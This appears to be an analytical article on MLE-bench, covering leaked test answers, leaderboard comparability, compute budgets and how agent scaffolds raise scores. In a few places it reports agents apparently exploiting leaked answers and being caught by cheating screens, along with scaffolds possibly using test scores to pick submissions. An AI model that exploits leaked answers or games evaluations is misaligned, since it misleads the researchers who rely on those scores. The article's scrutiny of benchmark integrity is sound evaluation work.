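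Leaks like these are easy to introduce when building a test set from old training data. Files that describe the answers are harmless in a training set, but they have to be removed when the same examples become test questions.

The four tasks can add at most 5.3 points to an agent's score on the full benchmark (4 of 75), and only if the agent would otherwise have failed all four. Two papers with per-task scores, *ScienceFlow* and *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026), show that some recent agents win medals on these tasks, seemingly without using the leaks. Li, Murtadha and colleagues built Praxist, a scaffold in which twelve copies of an agent work on a task in parallel and pass selected findings to the next round. They compared Praxist running DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8.

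| Task | Complexity | Perfect score | ScienceFlow (mean of 3 runs) | Praxist | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza requests | low | 1 | 0.771 | 0.841 | not scored |
| Gesture recognition | medium | 0 | 0.218 | 0.034 | not scored |
| Kidney segmentation | medium | 1 | 0.968 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| Smartphone location | high | 0 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 6.28 |

No agent came close to a perfect score on the smartphone task, so the log file probably helped none of them. Praxist's pizza score is also well short of perfect. ScienceFlow won a medal on the pizza task at least once, but it can't have used the username in all three of its runs. The other two tasks are harder to judge. Praxist's gesture score is close to perfect, but it passed Li and colleagues' own integrity check and may reflect a good method. ScienceFlow won its first kidney medal after 27 minutes on average, faster than on any other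 medium-complexity task. That could be because of a leak or because the task is easy.

The missing Claude Code scores are more suspicious. After the run, Li and colleagues applied the benchmark's screen for severe cheating, which left five tasks without a score. Two of the five are among the four leaking tasks. Five tasks picked at random would include two or more of those four about one time in fifty, so Claude Code probably found at least some of the leaks by itself.

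The gap between the two agents depends on how those five tasks are counted. Li and colleagues counted them as failures, which gave Claude Code 55 medals out of 75 (73.3%), compared with 60 (80.0%) for Praxist. If all five had counted as medals, Claude Code would have tied Praxist. If they had been left out, Claude Code's rate would have been 78.6%.

Praxist lost medals to a similar check. Li and colleagues threw out 85,960 of its attempts for breaking their integrity policy. On nine tasks, the best attempt had descended from a contaminated one, so they replaced it with a clean submission. As a result, Praxist received a lower medal on two tasks and no medal on two more, which left it with 60 medals instead of 62, a difference of 2.7 points.

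Several other faults on the list probably make tasks harder. One task's sample submission lacks some columns, and another's data omits molecules that the agent needs for the test set. ScienceFlow never won a medal on either. The speech-recognition task is harder because the test set contains many more labels than it should, but easier because the same speakers appear in training and test. Agents from 2024 and 2026 faced the same faults, so the faults affect the level of the scores more than the differences between entries.

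### Disarray, LoongFlow and the leakage flag

The leaderboard has a column for known leakage, but the maintainers fill it in only when a team says that its agent used leaked test labels, and only for entries submitted after 24 April 2025. A dash means that nobody declared a leak. Under the submission instructions, teams provide grading reports, which list the scores, but they don't have to share code or run the repository's detectors for rule violations and plagiarism. The repository lists no code for PiEvolve, Thesis, ML-Master 2.0 or Famou-Agent 2.0.

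The two flagged entries are Disarray, which combines four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and LoongFlow, which uses the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. Disarray has a medal rate of 77.78% and LoongFlow 62.66%. If both agents won medals on all four leaking tasks, and only because of the leaks, then without those medals Disarray would fall to 72.4% and LoongFlow to 57.3%.

Disarray would then still be about 8 points above Famou-Agent 2.0, the best entry without a flag. Its biggest lead is on the 15 high-complexity tasks, where it won 10.7 medals per run. The best unflagged result there is 7, and only one of the 15 tasks has a known leak. Either Disarray's four models and its scaffold are much better on hard tasks, or it used information from tasks that aren't on the list. The team hasn't released the code, so outsiders can't tell which.

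LoongFlow's position is less strange because its code is public and even its full score of 62.66% is close to what other scaffolds reached that month with the larger Gemini 3 Pro. But the score isn't evidence that a small model in a good scaffold matches a large one, because the leaks may account for the difference.

A scaffold can also leak test information when the tasks themselves have no flaws, if it grades candidate solutions on the test set and uses the results to choose among them. The dispute over Famou-Agent is about this kind of leak. The 5.3-point ceiling doesn't apply here, because test scores could help on all 75 tasks. Praxist raises a similar question, because Li and colleagues report, for each task, the highest-scoring officially graded attempt that passed their integrity check. Under the standard rules, an agent picks one submission by its own validation score and never sees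 the official grade.

### Hours and hardware

The leaderboard has entries with 12, 24 and 36 hours per task. PiEvolve's paired entries are the best evidence for what the difference is worth. The second 12 hours added seven medals per run, and five of them were on medium-complexity tasks:

| PiEvolve | Low (of 22) | Medium (of 38) | High (of 15) | All (of 75) | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
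| 12 hours | 16.3 | 17.3 | 5.3 | 39 | 52.0% |
| 24 hours | 17.7 | 22.3 | 6.0 | 46 | 61.3% |

Extra running time is enough to explain some apparent improvements in scaffolds. For example, MLE-STAR-Pro scored 38.67% in version 1.0 and 44.00% in version 1.5, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but version 1.0 had 12 hours and version 1.5 had 24. If the extra time raised MLE-STAR-Pro's score by the same factor as PiEvolve's (1.18), version 1.0 would have scored about 45.6% in 24 hours, slightly more than version 1.5. The published scores therefore don't show that the changes to the scaffold helped.

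Hardware is harder to account for, partly because few teams have measured its effect. *ScienceFlow* reports a loss of 6.7 points with one graphics processor instead of two, but this is only an estimate from the records of the two-processor runs. ScienceFlow used two processors on six tasks and won medals on all six. The one-processor estimate has 6, 5 and 4 fewer medals in the three runs, about what one would get by counting all six tasks as failures.

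This probably overstates the loss. On four of the six tasks, ScienceFlow's first medal came in under 12 hours on average. If one processor took twice as long as two, those four medals would still have arrived within 24 hours. ScienceFlow would then lose medals on only two tasks, and the second processor would add at most 2.7 points instead of 6.7. This assumes that the models would have fitted in one processor's memory, which the paper doesn't establish.

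Praxist used far more hardware than the benchmark's default setup, which gives each task 24 hours on one A10, a much slower GPU than the H100. Praxist could run eight experiments at once on a task, each on its own H100, for 24 hours on 70 of the tasks and 36 hours on the other five. That allowed up to 192 H100-hours on each of the 70 tasks, though actual use was lower because many tasks stopped early.

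The value of a scaffold can depend on the budget too. ScienceFlow saves the state of its working folder so it can return to an earlier point, storing only what has changed since the last save. Its developers estimated that with 32 GiB of disk space per task, saving full copies instead would cause nine medal-winning tasks to run out of space and lower the medal rate from 70.2% to 59.1%. That 11-point advantage would disappear on a machine with a large disk.

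Teams also spend very different amounts on model calls, and the leaderboard doesn't record this spending. Li and colleagues put the cost of running 75 tasks at $3,054 for Praxist and $38,370 for Claude Code, or about $41 and $512 per task. Prices differ between models, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much work each model did.

### Repeated attempts

In the original 2024 experiments, letting o1-preview try each task eight times raised its medal rate from about 17% to 34.1%, counting a task as won if any attempt earned a medal. That gain of about 17 points is twice the 8.5 points that separate o1-preview from GPT-4o in AIDE. How much an agent can gain from more attempts depends on whether its medals are spread evenly across tasks. If $p_i$ is the probability of a medal on task $i$ in one attempt, the share of tasks with at least one medal in $k$ independent attempts is

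$$P_k = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{i=1}^{75}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

With $\bar p$ as the average of the $p_i$, this always lies between two limits:

$$\bar p \;\le\; P_k \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k.$$

The lower limit applies if the agent always wins medals on the same tasks and never on the others. The upper limit applies if every task is equally likely to yield a medal. For o1-preview, with $\bar p = 0.169$ and $k = 8$, the limits are 16.9% and 77.3%. Its actual score of 34.1% is nearer the lower limit because there were many tasks on which it could not win a medal however often it tried.

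ScienceFlow gained much less from repetition. Its three runs won medals on 54, 53 and 51 tasks, an average of 70.2%. The other two runs won no medals on tasks that the best run had missed, so the combined rate was 72.0%, compared with an upper limit of 97.4% for three attempts. One plausible reason is that ScienceFlow tries many approaches within a single 24-hour run, so starting again adds little.

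Scaffolds can run several attempts internally and keep the one with the best validation score. The leaderboard counts this as a single run, although the agent gets some of the benefit that o1-preview got from eight separate tries. Some of the gain that seems to come from a better search method may therefore come from more attempts.

### What an agent knows before it starts

Chan and colleagues tested for contamination by disguising task descriptions and found that GPT-4o did equally well, but they tested only that one model, from 2024. Their test could also miss contamination, because a model may recognise a contest from its filenames or columns even if the description is unfamiliar, or remember which methods tend to win contests of a particular kind. Models with later training data may also have read about MLE-bench itself, since the list of leaking files and solutions from several scaffolds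 are public.

Contamination would mostly distort comparisons between models. What a model memorised in training stays the same as long as the model does, so a rise in its score must have another cause. A newer model trained on more Kaggle solutions could score higher without being better at engineering, which would exaggerate the model's share of the gains in a crossed experiment.

Scaffolds can bring in outside knowledge as well. ML-Master 2.0 practised on 407 other Kaggle competitions before starting the benchmark. That is reasonable for an engineering system, but the 24 hours per task don't include the practice. AIDE had no such practice, which matters when comparing their scores.

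In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict what a program will print when it runs, including its errors and validation score, so that an agent can compare several programs and run only the most promising. The training data came from 497,056 programs that agents had written for 17 MLE-bench Lite tasks, about 29,000 per task. On those same 17 tasks, searching with this model improved mean performance by up to 22.1%.

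They disclose this overlap and made sure that none of the programs used to test the predictions were copies of training programs. The design is fine for their purpose of showing that predicted results can guide a search. But the result would be misleading as a leaderboard entry, because the 12 hours per trial leave out the time spent running half a million programs on the same tasks. It also isn't clear how much of the improvement would carry over to a new contest.

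### From runs to a reported score

The leaderboard's three-run average prevents some of the worst comparisons, but papers can report their results differently. *ScienceFlow* uses its average as the headline figure and gives 72.0% only as the agent's best result. The choice matters little there because the two figures differ by 1.8 points. Reporting the best result from o1-preview's eight attempts instead of the average would double its score.

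Li and colleagues do not compare Praxist's 80.0% with the public leaderboard, because they ran each of their agents once on the full set, whereas leaderboard entries are averages over several runs under different conventions. They compare Praxist only with a Claude Code baseline that they ran on the same hardware with the same grader. This is sensible, though the two agents still differed in base model, scaffold and spending. One run of each is also limited evidence. ScienceFlow's three runs have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, which would give the difference between two single runs a standard error of about 2.9 points. The 6.7-point gap between Praxist and the baseline is probably not just luck, but it could disappear depending on how the five unscored tasks are treated.

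The choice of tasks can change the result too. Ko and colleagues left out five of the 22 Lite tasks because their agents rarely made progress on them. Dropping hard tasks raises the average: an agent with medals on 10 of the remaining 17 tasks would score 59%, but if it failed the other five, its Lite score would be 45%. The team behind another scaffold, EurekAgent, used seven tasks, so a single medal changes the score by 14 percentage points.

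Li and colleagues' paper shows that selecting tasks can reverse a comparison even when all the results are published. Of the 19 tasks they picked for a detailed table, Praxist has the better raw score on 12 and Claude Code on seven. On the other 51 tasks where both have a score, Claude Code leads 29 to 21 with one tie, so it is narrowly ahead overall, 36 to 33.

The choice of measure also affects how agents compare. Claude Code has the better raw score on more tasks, but Praxist has more medals (60 to 55) and many more golds (49 to 34). Li and colleagues explain that Praxist clears medal thresholds more often. Ko and colleagues instead use the average percentile among human competitors, which rises with every place gained. An agent that improves from the 30th to the 70th percentile on many tasks would score much higher on that measure but might win no additional medals.

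The thresholds are especially fragile on three low-complexity tasks that Chan and colleagues list as having crowded leaderboards, where the top score is very close to the median. On one of them, a contest to detect toxic comments, Li and colleagues report that Praxist improved its score from 0.9862 to 0.9875 over two rounds, mostly by averaging more language models. Gains this small can move an entry up many places on a crowded leaderboard. Across the three tasks, they could change a benchmark score by up to 4 points. Much of that is noise, but an agent with time to average more models has a real advantage.

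Counting missing results as failures lowers scores, and five entries, including both from PiEvolve, are noted as padded this way. The missing results must be individual tasks rather than whole runs. If an agent had a medal rate of $r$ in two runs and the third was missing entirely, its standard error would be $r/3$, or about 20 points at PiEvolve's level, but PiEvolve's is 0.77. Padding a model's first entry lowers its starting score, so its later gain looks larger than it was.

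Teams could also run an agent more than three times and submit the best three runs. There is no evidence that anyone has done so, but the instructions don't guard against it. For an agent with ScienceFlow's standard deviation, picking the best three of six runs would add about 1.4 points on average, more than the 1.3-point gap between the top two unflagged entries.

### How much of the gains these causes could explain

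The known leaks are easiest to check against the post-release gains, because they are worth at most four medals per run. For the worst case, suppose that each model's first entry won none of those four medals and the later one won all of them, purely because of the leaks:

| Base model | Gain on the leaderboard (points) | Gain left without the four tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 5.3 | 0 |
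| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.8 | 8.4 |

The worst case is unlikely for the three smaller gains. For example, most of o1-preview's extra medals were on low-complexity tasks, only one of which leaks, so at least some of its gain must have another source. Still, leaks and variation between runs are together large enough that I wouldn't put much weight on a difference of about 5 points between two entries.

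These effects are too small to explain the whole rise from 17% to 64%. The time limit doesn't explain it either, because both entries had 24 hours per task. Hardware may have contributed more, but the best published estimates of its effect within a single scaffold are below 7 points, and the 2024 agents often left much of their time unused.

Two causes have not been quantified. One is prior knowledge in newer models, which would inflate the gains credited to models. The other is the use of test scores during the search, which would inflate the gains credited to scaffolds and matters most for Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16-point gain. The planned second version of MLE-bench should remove the leaking files, and its leaderboard will mark which version each entry used. Repairing the tasks won't stop a scaffold from using the grader, and ruling that out would require an outside team to rerun the agent without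 access to the test answers.

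## How newer scaffolds raise the score of an unchanged model

Most of the rise on the leaderboard must come from the models and the scaffolds. AIDE drafts, repairs and improves one script at a time. Later scaffolds differ from it mainly in how they choose which script to work on, what they keep from earlier attempts, how they score candidates, and how much Kaggle knowledge they start with.

Most of the evidence comes from ablations, experiments in which a team removes or swaps one part of a scaffold and keeps the base model and tasks the same. An ablation measures how much a finished scaffold's score drops without the part, which equals the gain from adding that part last. The drops therefore don't sum to the scaffold's total gain. If two parts do similar jobs, removing either one lowers the score only a little, so both look unimportant. If neither works without the other, removing either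 one loses the same medals, so adding the two drops counts those medals twice.

### Search over candidate solutions

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) split a scaffold into operators and a search policy. An operator writes a new script from an existing one, or from the task description alone at the start. The policy chooses which script the next operator works on. In AIRA-dojo, the scaffold they built at Meta, they could swap either part and keep the other.

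AIRA-dojo has four operators: draft, improve, debug and analyse. Each is a prompt template that the scaffold fills in and sends to the base model in a single call. *DrugSAGE* (2026), a study of agents for drug discovery, reprints a version of the draft prompt. The model receives the task description, an overview of the data and a time limit, and must return exactly one promising approach as a complete Python script. The improve prompt adds the previous script and its output, and the debug prompt focuses on fixing a broken script. The weakness of this design is that the model gets only one turn per call. In the *DrugSAGE* version, it is not allowed to explore the data first, and if its script crashes, fixing it takes a separate call.

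Toledo and colleagues tried three policies. The greedy policy always improves the best script so far, as AIDE does, and can spend a whole run polishing an approach that has nowhere left to go. The evolutionary policy keeps a population of scripts, picks parents at random with a bias towards the better ones, and asks the model to change one parent or combine two. Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, divides its effort between promising branches and neglected ones. At each level of the tree it follows the child $i$ with the highest value of

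$$\text{UCT}(i) = Q_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{N_i}}$$

where $Q_i$ is the average reward from script $i$ and its descendants, $N_i$ is the number of times the search has passed through $i$, and $N$ is the number of times it has passed through the parent. AIRA-dojo uses validation scores as rewards. One contest may measure error in dollars and another the share of correct answers, so according to *FML-bench* (2026), a comparison of agents' search strategies, the scaffold first rescales the scores by the lowest and highest seen so far.

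The constant $c$ sets how much the search favours less-visited branches. Suppose a parent has ten visits, and one child has an average reward of 1.8 from nine of them while the other has a reward of 1.0 from one. With $c=\sqrt2$ their values are 2.53 and 3.19, so the search tries the less-visited child again. With $c=0.5$ the values are 2.06 and 1.77, so it returns to the child with the higher average reward.

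Toledo and colleagues report that their best combination of policy and operators raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 39.6% to 47.7%. Their abstract doesn't name the agent or base model behind either figure, and neither figure matches the leaderboard, where AIDE with o1-preview has 35.9% on these 22 tasks and AIRA-dojo with o3 has 55.0%. It is therefore unsafe to assume that the 8.1-point gain came from one unchanged model. Chen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running AIDE and AIRA-dojo with the same models on the same hardware. AIRA-dojo scored 1.3 points higher with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.4 points higher with Gemini 3 Pro, but variation between runs could explain either difference.

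A better search policy alone may not help much. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping team, notes that the more advanced policies in AIRA-dojo had no statistically significant advantage over greedy search when the operators were fixed prompts. It adds that noisy validation scores may have hidden a real advantage.

Tree search also keeps branches separate, so an idea that works in one branch doesn't reach the others. Du and colleagues designed MLEvolve so that a prompt can include scripts from anywhere in the search, which turns the tree into a graph. When three scripts in a row fail to improve on their branch's best, the scaffold prompts the model to review the branch's recent history. Later in the run, it may also show the model strong scripts from other branches. After six steps without a new overall best, it starts a new branch that combines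 the best attempts so far. In a contest on recognising birds from sound recordings, one branch had stalled with a loss function that let the many easy negative examples outweigh the few bird calls. The model found a more suitable loss function in another branch's script and used that instead.

MLEvolve also narrows its search as time runs out. It lowers $c$ during the run, and from the halfway point it increasingly skips the tree and picks directly from the three best scripts. Du and colleagues found that it spread its effort over the equivalent of 4.8 branches early in a run and 2.8 late, while a standard tree search stayed near 4.3 throughout. When they replaced MLEvolve's search with the standard one, it won 15 medals on the 22 Lite tasks instead of 18.

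### Memory across attempts

AIDE keeps its prompts short by giving the model a summary of earlier attempts instead of the full record. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science*, describe how ML-Master 2.0 does this with three levels of memory:

1. The scaffold looks up notes from earlier competitions whose descriptions resemble the new task and puts them in the first prompt.
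2. Once it has a working script, the model plans a phase of work, with several directions and several concrete suggestions for each. The scaffold runs the suggestions in parallel.
3. During the phase, prompts include the full code, error messages and scores from that phase.
4. At the end of the phase, the model condenses this record into a short note on what worked, and only the note appears in later prompts.
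5. At the end of the task, the model condenses the whole run into a note for future competitions.

In a contest on diseases of apple leaves, for example, one phase note recorded that moving to a larger image network had been the decisive change. On the pizza-request task, the longest prompt had about 70,000 tokens (pieces of words). It would have had more than 200,000 if the scaffold had kept everything. The risk is that a detail missing from the note is lost for the rest of the run.

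MLEvolve searches its records instead of summarising them. After the model drafts a plan, the scaffold retrieves similar earlier plans and their results, and after a crash it retrieves similar errors that the model has already fixed. The model can also consult MLEvolve's library of recommended models when it writes its first scripts. It decides what to change in response to one prompt and makes the change in response to another, usually by editing a few lines of a working script.

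Both teams removed these parts one at a time on MLE-bench Lite:

| Scaffold and base model | Part removed | Medals (of 22) | Medal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Master 2.0, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | none | 16 | 72.7 |
| | notes on finished phases | 13 | 59.1 |
| | notes from other competitions | 12 | 54.5 |
| | record of the current phase | 5 | 22.7 |
| MLEvolve, Gemini 3.1 Pro | none | 18 | 81.8 |
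| | graph search | 15 | 68.2 |
| | run memory and model library | 15 | 68.2 |
| | separate planning and editing | 16 | 72.7 |

ML-Master 2.0 can't refine its code at all without the current record, so the row with five medals is less a test of memory than a rough measure of how far the model gets without working iteratively.

Zhu and colleagues ran each version once. Du and colleagues' rates all correspond to whole numbers of medals, which suggests that they did the same. Over three runs, each complete scaffold's medal count on these 22 tasks had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 medals. If the reduced versions vary about as much as the complete ones, a loss of three or four medals is probably real, but the loss of two in the last row is less certain.

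This ablation is better evidence than the 92.7% relative improvement that Zhu and colleagues report over the first ML-Master. That comparison also reflects a change of base model, from DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and an increase in the time limit from 12 hours to 24.

Du and colleagues tested the effect of removing smaller parts of MLEvolve on nine tasks from all three levels of complexity. The full scaffold won six medals. It won four without the model library, four without the run memory, and three without the prompts that review a branch's history. Removing the late focus on the three best scripts lost only one medal, but it caused the largest drop in the average share of human competitors beaten, from 82.4% to 71.4%. Nine tasks are too few to rank the parts, and one of them is the kidney contest with leaked answers.

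Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, ran a more controlled test of memory. They gave one simple agent 100 attempts at each of ten MLE-bench contests, limited every prompt to 32,000 tokens, and changed one part of the memory at a time. They ran the agent with three OpenAI models: the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and the hosted GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol. Scores are scaled so that a do-nothing submission gets 0 and one at the gold-medal threshold gets 100.

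| Memory design | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest attempts only (baseline) | 70.5 | 86.1 | 93.2 |
| Latest attempts and a running summary of older ones | 71.6 | 86.4 | 91.6 |
| A short digest of every attempt, with full records on request | 76.1 | 89.7 | 94.7 |
| Baseline, with deletion of lessons that the model stops using | 73.8 | 87.6 | 94.1 |

The digests did best with every model. They showed the model an average of 42 past attempts in about 12,100 tokens, while the baseline showed six in 18,400 tokens. After the first tenth of a run, 12.0% of attempts with digests set a new best score, compared with 10.2% in the baseline. The running summary used as few tokens as the digests but helped little on average, probably because it lost details as the history grew. ML-Master 2.0 falls between the running summary and the digests, since it keeps a separate note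 for each phase but not for each attempt.

Digests closed a similar share of the distance to the gold threshold for all three models, at 19% for gpt-oss-120b, 26% for GPT-6 Luna and 22% for GPT-6 Sol. The gain in points shrank from 5.6 with gpt-oss-120b to 1.5 with GPT-6 Sol, but the stronger models had less room to improve. Tam and colleagues also tested the agent on KernelBench, which measures how well models write fast graphics-processor code and has no gold threshold. GPT-6 Luna gained the most on that benchmark.

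They then combined digests and deletion in a scaffold called MLEvolver, which is different from MLEvolve, and compared it with AIDE on the Lite tasks. With GPT-6 Sol and 100 attempts each, MLEvolver won 16 medals and AIDE won 13. MLEvolver's score on the 100-point scale was 1.4% higher, so several of AIDE's results must have been just short of a medal. These figures can't be compared with the leaderboard, because the agent saw its official grade after every attempt.

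### Validation scores and the final submission

AIRA-dojo, like AIDE, loses medals because it selects its submission by validation score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite an experiment in which selecting by true test score instead raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points. For each of those additional medals, the agent had already written a good enough script but did not submit it.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. If a run produces 100 equally good scripts and each validation score has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest score will overstate its script's quality by about $2.5\sigma$ on average, and by more in a longer run. In AIDE and AIRA-dojo the errors can be large, because each script computes its own score, often on its own split of the data. A script with an easier split can outscore a better one. A bug in the scoring code can even produce a perfect score,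 which no correctly scored script can beat.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues built AIRA2, Meta's successor to AIRA-dojo, to remove three bottlenecks. The first is this gap between validation and test scores. The second is that earlier scaffolds run one experiment at a time on one GPU, which allows between 1 and 20 scripts a day on heavy tasks. The third is that the model gets a single turn per operator.

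To narrow the gap between validation and test scores, AIRA2 takes the scoring away from the scripts:

1. Before the search starts, it splits the labelled data once into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice.
2. The model sees only the training labels. When it submits a script, AIRA2 runs the script in a separate container, scores it on the search portion and returns nothing but the score.
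3. When time runs out, AIRA2 submits the script that does best on the final portion, which has played no part in the search.

A fixed split still gives imperfect scores, but every script is scored on the same examples, so much of the error is common to all of them and doesn't affect their order. AIRA2 doesn't retrain the winning script on all the training data, so the final model is trained without a fifth of it.

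Hambardzumyan and colleagues then switched AIRA2 back to self-reported scores and changed nothing else. They measured performance by percentile rank, $100 \times (N-R)/(N-1)$ for rank $R$ among $N$ entries on the contest's original leaderboard. After 24 hours, AIRA2's average percentile rank was 71.8 with hidden scoring and 56.8 with self-reported scores. After 72 hours, the averages were 76.0 and 56.3, so the version with self-reported scores did not improve with two more days.

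Earlier work had blamed this kind of stagnation on overfitting, in which the agent adapts its scripts to quirks of the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested that explanation by choosing the submission with the search portion of the data, which the agent had optimized against for the whole run. Test performance still rose over time and was almost as good as when they used the untouched portion. Inconsistent scoring therefore caused most of the stagnation in these runs. They acknowledge that real overfitting may appear once agents get more compute.

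### Parallel search, tools and the change of model in AIRA2

AIRA2 runs eight workers at once, each with its own H200 graphics processor. A worker can use more than one prompt to inspect the data, try out code, read errors and fix them before it submits a script. The workers share a population of scripts, and whenever one is free, AIRA2 gives it a parent script to modify or, 15% of the time, two parents to combine. To choose a parent, AIRA2 numbers the scripts upwards from 1 for the worst, and script number $k$ has a chance of selection proportional to $k^{1/T}$. The team set $T=0.2$, so the chance is proportional to $k^5$. With ten scripts, the best has a 45% chance of selection, the next best 27% and the third 15%. The workers therefore concentrate on a few strong scripts without all working on the same one.

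The tasks were the 30 in MLE-bench-30, of which 20 are medium-complexity, and each version ran three times on each task:

| Version of AIRA2 | Base model | Percentile rank, 3 h | 24 h | 72 h | Medal rate, 24 h (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 | 72.2 |
| Full | Gemini 3 Pro | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 | 57.8 |
| Four processors | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 | 55.6 |
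| One processor | Gemini 3 Pro | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 | 41.1 |
| Eight processors, no shared population | Gemini 3 Pro | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 | 45.9 |
| Single-turn operators | Gemini 3 Pro | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 | 52.2 |
| Self-reported scores | Gemini 3 Pro | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 46.5 |

Giving the model several turns made the least difference. Multi-turn operators scored 5.5 points higher than single-turn operators after three hours but only 2.3 points higher after 72, so a simple scaffold does nearly as well given enough time. The standard error of each percentile rank is about 3.5 points, but that includes the variation between easy and hard tasks, which largely cancels out when two versions run the same tasks.

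Eight processors helped little unless the workers could build on each other's scripts. Without a shared population of scripts, the eight workers scored 65.2 after 72 hours, barely above the 63.5 of a single processor. With a shared population, AIRA2 scored 59.9 after three hours on eight processors and 56.8 after 24 hours on one processor, although both runs used 24 processor-hours. Going from four processors to eight added almost nothing.

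Replacing Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the percentile score by 9.7 points after 24 hours and the medal rate by 14.4 points. That is more than the tools added, and less than hidden scoring added on the percentile scale. The headline results of 81.5 and 83.1 come from the newer model. With the older one, AIRA2 scored 71.8 after 24 hours, slightly below the 72.7 of CobraAgent, the strongest other scaffold in the comparison.

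AIRA2 and CobraAgent use the same generation of model, but AIRA2 has the advantage of more processors. CobraAgent combines Gemini 3.1 Pro with a smaller Gemini model and runs on one processor for 24 hours, while AIRA2 uses eight processors. After the same 24 processor-hours, AIRA2 scored 71.7, about level with CobraAgent. CobraAgent has the higher medal rate, at 78.9% against AIRA2's 72.2% after 24 hours and 76.7% after 72. AIRA2 wins gold more often, at 41.1% against 16.7% after 24 hours, which raises its average percentile. Which scaffold is better depends on whether a narrow bronze counts as much as a first place.

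Hambardzumyan and colleagues also found that a simple formula predicts AIRA2's percentile rank from the number of workers $n$ and the hours $t$:

$$P(n,t) = 100\,\frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = \alpha\,\log(\gamma t+1)\,\log(\beta n+1).$$

For Gemini 3 Pro, with logarithms to base 10, the fitted values are $\alpha=0.973$, $\beta=4.854$ and $\gamma=2.631$. They give scores of 57.4 for one worker and 73.8 for eight after 24 hours, close to the measured 56.8 and 71.8. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the team kept $\beta$, refitted the other two constants on runs with one and two workers, and predicted the eight-worker results with a typical error of 3.6 points. A tester could therefore use a few smaller runs in the same scaffold to estimate how much a larger budget would raise a model's score. The formula assumes that the score approaches 100 with unlimited resources, so it is less reliable far outside the tested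 range.

### Lessons from human solutions

AIRA2 gives its workers no advice about how to win Kaggle contests. In *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) instead kept the scaffold fixed and changed only the advice. They collected 160 Kaggle contests in 12 fields, such as medical images and time series, and held out one contest in each field as a test. An agent called MLE-InsightForge read the winners' write-ups and code for the other 148. It produced 148 notes on the decisions behind the winning solutions to single contests, 12 on good practice in a field, and 16 on diagnosing and fixing common problems. Each item in a note pairs a condition an agent can check with an action and a reason.

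Jin and colleagues took unusual care to prevent leaks. They removed any source contest that the test contest could have influenced, such as a later edition of the same series. They also blocked the agent from 1,985 URL patterns related to the test contests.

The agent that used the notes ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and had 12 hours per contest. Over six runs of each of the 12 test contests, its average normalised score was 0.302 without notes and 0.676 when it could open notes on demand, a rise of 123.9%. Putting all the notes into the first prompt gave almost the same result, 0.673. With notes on demand, the average score rose on all 12 contests, and the rise was statistically significant on 11 of them.

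The percentage overstates the practical improvement because each contest's scores are normalised to a scale that runs from the worst to the best result in the main experiment. On a contest to match photographs of the same scene, the notes raised the raw score by 67%, from 21.1 to 35.2, but raised the normalised score by 681%, because the agent without notes was close to the bottom of the scale. The result therefore can't be converted into a gain in medal rate.

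In an electricity-forecasting contest, an agent's test error was much lower when it had notes from unrelated forecasting contests. The real forecasting service delivers customer data two days late. Without the notes, the agent ignored this delay when it validated its model, so its validation error was only 29.24 but its test error was 234.15. The notes included advice to match validation to the information available at prediction time. In a comparable run with the notes, the validation error was slightly worse, at 31.91, but the test error was 57.12. AIRA2 uses hidden scoring to tackle the same gap between validation and test error, although a random split like AIRA2's wouldn't have reproduced a two-day delay.

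Some of the gain may come from extra effort rather than new information. With notes, the agent worked for 292 minutes per contest instead of 228 and used more than three times as many reasoning tokens. It opened any of the detailed notes in only 19 of the 72 runs that provided them on demand, so most of the benefit came from the field summary and the one-line descriptions in the first prompt. The field summaries alone raised the score to 0.595.

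Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, but only on two contests. On photograph matching, the notes raised its score from 42.8, just below the gold threshold of 43.34, to 52.0. On the other contest, the improvement wasn't statistically significant. This is some evidence that the notes help a strong model, but most of it comes from photograph matching, where they had helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash the most. GPT-6.1 Sol without notes scored higher on photograph matching than DeepSeek-V4-Flash with them.

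Other scaffolds bring in outside knowledge with fewer safeguards. Jin and colleagues point out that an agent searching the web during a run can find the winning solution to the contest it is working on, and that teams rarely report whether their knowledge bases exclude the test contests. ML-Master 2.0 excluded MLE-bench contests from its practice set by name, but the set could still have included a later edition of one of them. Such concerns are one reason the maintainers of the MLE-bench leaderboard have paused new submissions.

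### One base model in six scaffolds

Hambardzumyan and colleagues list published results for other scaffolds on the same 30 tasks. Six of the results, including one for AIRA2, are for Gemini 3 Pro on a single GPU. Jin and colleagues' survey shows which scaffolds bring in outside knowledge.

| Scaffold | Outside knowledge | Percentile rank | Medal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
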